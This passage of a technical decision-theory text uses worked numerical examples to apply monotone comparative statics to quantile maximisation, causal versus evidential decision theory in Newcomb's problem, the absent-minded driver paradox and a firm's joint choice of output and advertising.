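V(x,t) = u(x,q(t)).

A first-order dominance shift never lowers q(t), so raising t either leaves the state unchanged or raises it. Hence if u satisfies single crossing in (x;s), V satisfies single crossing in (x;t). Under expected utility, a likelihood-ratio shift was needed because single crossing had to be preserved under a weighted sum of gains, but V involves no such sum.

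In the earlier three-state example, the gains from the high action were −1, 4 and 1, and the expected gain turned negative when beliefs moved from (0.6, 0.4, 0) to (0.6, 0, 0.4). These gains arise, for example, if the low action pays (0, 5, 10) and the high action pays (−1, 9, 11), so that both payoffs rise with the state. Someone who maximises the median compares the payoffs in state 1 under both beliefs, and so chooses the low action each time. The 0.7-quantile falls in state 2 under the first belief and state 3 under the second, so someone who maximises it chooses the high action under both.

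For a single τ, even dominance is more than we need, since only q(t) matters. Dominance is necessary if the prediction must hold for every τ and every single-crossing payoff that rises with the state.

The rule is more strongly ordinal than expected utility, because applying an increasing function to u inside the quantile has the same effect as applying it outside, so it never changes the best action. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied this rule and another with the same property, which maximises the probability that utility reaches a given level. If payoffs rise with the state, the action that reaches the level in the most states is optimal under the second rule, whatever the beliefs.

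For quantile maximisers, τ takes the place of risk aversion. Rostek shows that it ranks people by their tolerance of downside risk, from those who consider only the worst possible payoff (τ = 0) to those who consider only the best (τ = 1). A higher τ also raises the quantile of the state, so under the same conditions people with a higher τ choose higher actions.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the sizes of gains and losses in other states do not matter. The baker who sells loaves for 3 would bake exactly q(t) loaves whether a loaf cost 1 or 2 to make, whereas a baker who maximised expected profit would bake fewer at the higher cost. An investor choosing between a safe asset and a risky one would put everything into the risky asset if its τ-quantile return were higher than the safe return, and nothing if it were lower. Rostek advises against using the model where the spread of outcomes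 matters, because it does not capture a preference for diversification.

Quantile maximisation is also a form of rank-dependent utility, in which w jumps from 0 to 1 just above 1 − τ, so it has the same weakness when actions rank the states differently. In one example, τ is 0.8, the low action has payoffs (0, 1, −5), and the high action has payoffs (0, 1, 5) minus a cost of 4.5. When beliefs move from (0.75, 0, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), the 0.8-quantile of the low action rises from 0 to 1, while that of the high action stays at 0.5. The best action therefore falls, even though the payoff is supermodular and the new belief dominates the old one.

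## Objectives in which the action changes the probabilities

Apart from the firm that advertises, everyone so far has chosen an action that changes what happens in each state but not how likely each state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows what goes wrong if we assume this where it is false. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if she will pass the exam, and also if she will fail it, so she shouldn't study. But studying makes her more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives these numbers:

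| | Utility if she passes | Utility if she fails | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 | 0.9 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | 0.2 |

Not studying is better in each state, but its expected utility is −0.6, against 0.1 for studying.

### Two ways in which the parameter matters

Suppose there is a bad state and a good one. Let L(x) be the payoff in the bad state, D(x) the extra payoff in the good state, and p(x,t) the probability of the good state. The objective is

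V(x,t) = L(x) + p(x,t)D(x).

Its slope in x is

V_x = L′ + p_x·D + p·D′,

and since neither L nor D depends on t, the rate at which this slope changes with t is

V_xt = p_xt·D + p_t·D′.

In standard expected utility, p does not depend on x, so only the second term remains. It is positive if a higher t makes the good state more likely and a higher action gains more from the good state than a lower one does.

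The first term, which is new, is positive if a higher t makes the action more effective at bringing about the good state, and it grows with D, the amount at stake. The effectiveness itself, p_x, does not appear, so even if the action greatly raises the probability of the good state, this contributes nothing to V_xt unless the effect changes with t.

With just two actions, 0 and 1, the same calculation uses differences. If p(x,t) rises by Δp(x) when t rises, the gain from the higher action changes by

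D(0)·[Δp(1) − Δp(0)] + Δp(1)·[D(1) − D(0)].

For the student, D is 9 if she studies and 7 if she doesn't. Suppose the exam becomes easier, so that her probability of passing rises from 0.9 to 0.95 with study and from 0.2 to 0.7 without it. The first term is 7 × (0.05 − 0.5) = −3.15 and the second is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The gain from studying therefore falls by 3.05, from 0.70 to −2.35, and she stops studying. Her payoff is supermodular in study and the result, and the easier exam makes passing more likely whether or not she studies. Under standard expected utility, those two conditions would be enough to ensure that she kept studying, but here the easier exam also reduces how much studying raises her chance of passing.

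With more than two states, we need a condition that economists now call stochastic supermodularity, which Dziewulski and Quah trace to Topkis in 1968. For one action and one parameter, it requires each probability P(s ≥ k) to have increasing differences in x and t. V is then supermodular in (x,t) if beliefs rise with t by first-order dominance at each action, and the payoff rises with the state and is supermodular in x and s. We prove this by applying the two-state argument to each term of the earlier formula for an expected payoff.

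### Newcomb's problem

An action can be evidence about a state without affecting it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, we should think heads more likely on the next toss, though the first toss does not influence the second. Decision theorists disagree about whether p(x,t) should include evidence of this kind.

The two views lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A participant can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the participant would take one box, and nothing if it predicted that the participant would take both.

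Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the expected utility conditional on choosing it, while causal decision theory uses the expected utility that would result from the action. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines the second quantity precisely by imagining an outside intervention that sets the action and leaves unchanged everything the action doesn't cause.

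Let the good state be a full opaque box, and let one-boxing be the higher action. Let t be the predictor's accuracy, which we assume is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Under the evidential theory, the probability of a full box is t for a one-boxer and 1 − t for a two-boxer. The full box adds 1,000,000 to either action, and two-boxing adds 1,000 in either state. The gain from one-boxing is therefore

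(2t − 1)·1,000,000 − 1,000.

It rises with t and crosses zero at t = 0.5005. Under the causal theory, the choice cannot affect the box, so its probability of being full is the same for both actions and cancels. The gain is −1,000 at every t:

| Accuracy t | Evidential value of one box | Evidential value of two boxes | Evidential gain from one-boxing | Causal gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
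| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 | 0 | −1,000 |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 401,000 | 199,000 | −1,000 |
| 0.95 | 950,000 | 51,000 | 899,000 | −1,000 |

In the two-action formula, D is the same for both actions, so the second term is zero under either theory. The first term is positive under the evidential theory, because a more accurate predictor makes a full box more likely given one-boxing and less likely given two-boxing. It is zero under the causal theory.

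Both objectives are supermodular, since the gain from taking one box instead of two rises with t in the evidential objective and is constant in the causal one. We therefore can't use the test to choose between the theories. It shows only that greater accuracy can move an evidential decision maker from two boxes to one, but not from one to two, and that a causal decision maker takes two boxes at every level of accuracy.

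The accuracy t has to be conditional on the choice. Suppose 99 per cent of participants take one box and the predictor always predicts one-boxing. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but its prediction is unrelated to the choice. If t₁ is the accuracy for one-boxers and t₂ the accuracy for two-boxers, the evidential gain is

(t₁ + t₂ − 1)·1,000,000 − 1,000.

Here t₁ is 1 and t₂ is 0, so the gain is −1,000 and both theories recommend two boxes. Neal (2026) makes a similar point in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, in reply to Levi, who took accuracy to mean the overall rate of correct predictions and concluded that the problem has no determinate answer.

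Because the threshold is so close to one half, the two theories can conflict even when the predictor is far from perfect. Neal describes predictors that need only present-day technology and ordinary statistical patterns, and argues that taking both boxes is the rational choice in those cases.

Near-perfect prediction is different, according to Neal, because it would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Someone making the choice could not tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation, and a simulated choice does determine what goes into the box. Suppose the chooser thinks that the probability of being the simulation is r, and would in that case still care about the real participant's winnings. The causal gain from one-boxing is then

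r·1,000,000 − (1 − r)·1,000,

which rises with r and is positive once r exceeds about 0.001. Neal concludes that causal decision theory recommends one box in this case. The causal gain does not depend on accuracy as such, but it does depend on how the predictor achieves it.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike, the second term matters as well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses these prison terms, written as negative payoffs:

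| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −8 | −1 |

Let silence be the higher action and t the probability that the partner makes the same choice. A silent partner is worth 5 to someone who confesses and 7 to someone who stays silent, so D rises with the action. The evidential gain from silence is 12t − 8. The first term contributes 10 to the coefficient on t, and the second contributes 2. The gain is positive when t exceeds 2/3, and it is 1.6 at the textbook's value of t = 0.8.

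Under the causal theory, the relevant parameter is m, the probability that the partner stays silent whatever one does. The gain from staying silent is 2m − 3, which also rises, but only from −3 at m = 0 to −1 at m = 1. The objective is therefore supermodular in silence and m, but confessing is always the best action because the gain from silence is always negative.

### The absent-minded driver

The parameter can also change the payoff from one outcome, rather than the probabilities as in Newcomb's problem. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver planning a trip home on a motorway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (4), and missing both leads to a motel (1). The driver knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has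 already passed one.

He therefore has to use the same rule at both exits. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He can do better by randomising. Let q be the probability of driving on at each exit, B the value of home and C the value of the motel. He gets home if he drives on once and then turns off, and reaches the motel if he drives on twice, so

V = Bq(1 − q) + Cq².

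Setting the slope to zero gives q = B/[2(B − C)] when B is at least 2C. When B is smaller, he should always drive on. With B = 4 and C = 1, the best q is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

The driver gets home with probability q(1 − q), so the cross-derivative of V in q and B is the slope of that probability, 1 − 2q. A more valuable home therefore raises the return to increasing q when q is below 1/2 and lowers it when q is above 1/2, even though he can't get home without passing the first exit. In general, when an outcome becomes more valuable under every action, the return to a higher action rises only if that action makes the outcome more likely.

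V is therefore supermodular over the whole range neither in q and B nor in q and −B. But we can drop actions that could never be best. For any q below 1/2, the driver could use 1 − q instead. His chance of getting home would be the same, and he would be more likely to reach the motel and less likely to end up in the disastrous area. So if C is positive, the best q is above 1/2 for every B. On the remaining range 1 − 2q is never positive, and by Topkis's theorem the best q falls or stays the same as B rises. With C = 1:

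| Value of home, B | Best probability of driving on | Chance of getting home |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.667 | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.556 | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.505 | 25.0% |

When B is 10, for example, the best q is 5/9. The chance of getting home is highest at q = 1/2. The driver chooses a higher q only because it raises the chance of ending up at the motel, and the motel matters less as home becomes more valuable.

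The ordinal theory gives the same answer without dropping any actions. Raising q to q′ changes V by

(q′ − q)·[B(1 − q − q′) + C(q + q′)].

If q + q′ is at most 1, the gain from driving on more is positive for every positive B and C. If q + q′ is above 1, that gain falls as B rises. Either way, a higher B never turns a loss into a gain, so single crossing holds in q and −B over the whole range. We can also divide V by B to get q(1 − q) + (C/B)q². Its cross-derivative in q and C/B is 2q, which is never negative.

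The motel example doesn't need such a step. The cross-derivative of V in q and C is also 2q, so the best q rises or stays the same as C rises. With B = 4, the best q rises from 2/3 to 4/5 when C rises from 1 to 1.5.

These results concern the plan the driver makes before setting out. Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because he may want to change the plan at an exit. Let α be the probability he then assigns to being at the first exit. If he reconsiders q for this exit and any later one, he maximises

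α[q² + 4q(1 − q)] + (1 − α)[q + 4(1 − q)].

The cross-derivative in q and α is 7 − 6q, which is positive, so the driver's best probability of continuing, q, rises with α, the probability he assigns to being at the first exit. If α is 1, the best q is 2/3, the same as in his original plan. But if he follows that plan, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so α is 0.6 and the best q falls to 1/3.

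Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves show that the optimal plan is consistent if the driver acts as a collection of separate selves, each choosing only at the current exit and taking behaviour at the other as given. Suppose q is 2/3 at the other exit. If this is the first exit, driving on is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, against 0 for turning off. If it is the second, driving on is worth 1, against 4. With α = 0.6, the expected gain from driving on is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

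### Choosing output and advertising together

The advertising firm from Dziewulski and Quah tries to change the probabilities of different demand levels. It sells at a price of 1, must produce any shortfall later, and has a worst-case payoff that is supermodular in output and advertising.

For example, suppose demand will be 10 or 20 and producing z extra units later costs z²/10. Without advertising, the firm thinks the probability of high demand is between 0.4 and 0.6, and with advertising it thinks it is between 0.8 and 0.9. For outputs between 10 and 20, high demand is never worse than low demand, so the lowest probability gives the worst case. The best outputs, and the worst-case profits before paying for advertising, are:

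| Unit cost of output | Output without advertising | Profit | Output with advertising | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 7 | 17.5 | 10.5 |

If advertising costs 3, the firm does not advertise at the higher unit cost, where advertising would add only 2. At the lower unit cost, advertising would add 3.5, so the firm advertises and output rises from 10 to 17.5. Without the option to advertise, output would have risen only to 15. Cheaper advertising also raises both advertising and output. If the cost of advertising falls from 3 to 1 while output still costs 0.8 per unit, the firm starts to advertise and produces 15 units instead of 10.

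If the firm chose only output and the objective already included production costs, single crossing in (x;t) would be enough. But the firm chooses both output and advertising and subtracts a cost for each, so even single crossing in both directions is not enough. Suppose another firm's worst-case payoffs before costs are:

| | Low output | High output |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising | 2 | 8 |
| Advertising | 6 | 10 |

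Higher output and advertising each raise the payoff whatever the level of the other, so single crossing holds for each choice with respect to the other. But the gain from higher output falls from 6 to 4 when the firm advertises, so the payoff is not supermodular. If the extra output costs 4.5 and advertising costs 3, the best plan is high output without advertising, which earns 3.5. If the cost of advertising falls to 2, output falls too, because the best plan is now low output with advertising, which earns 4.
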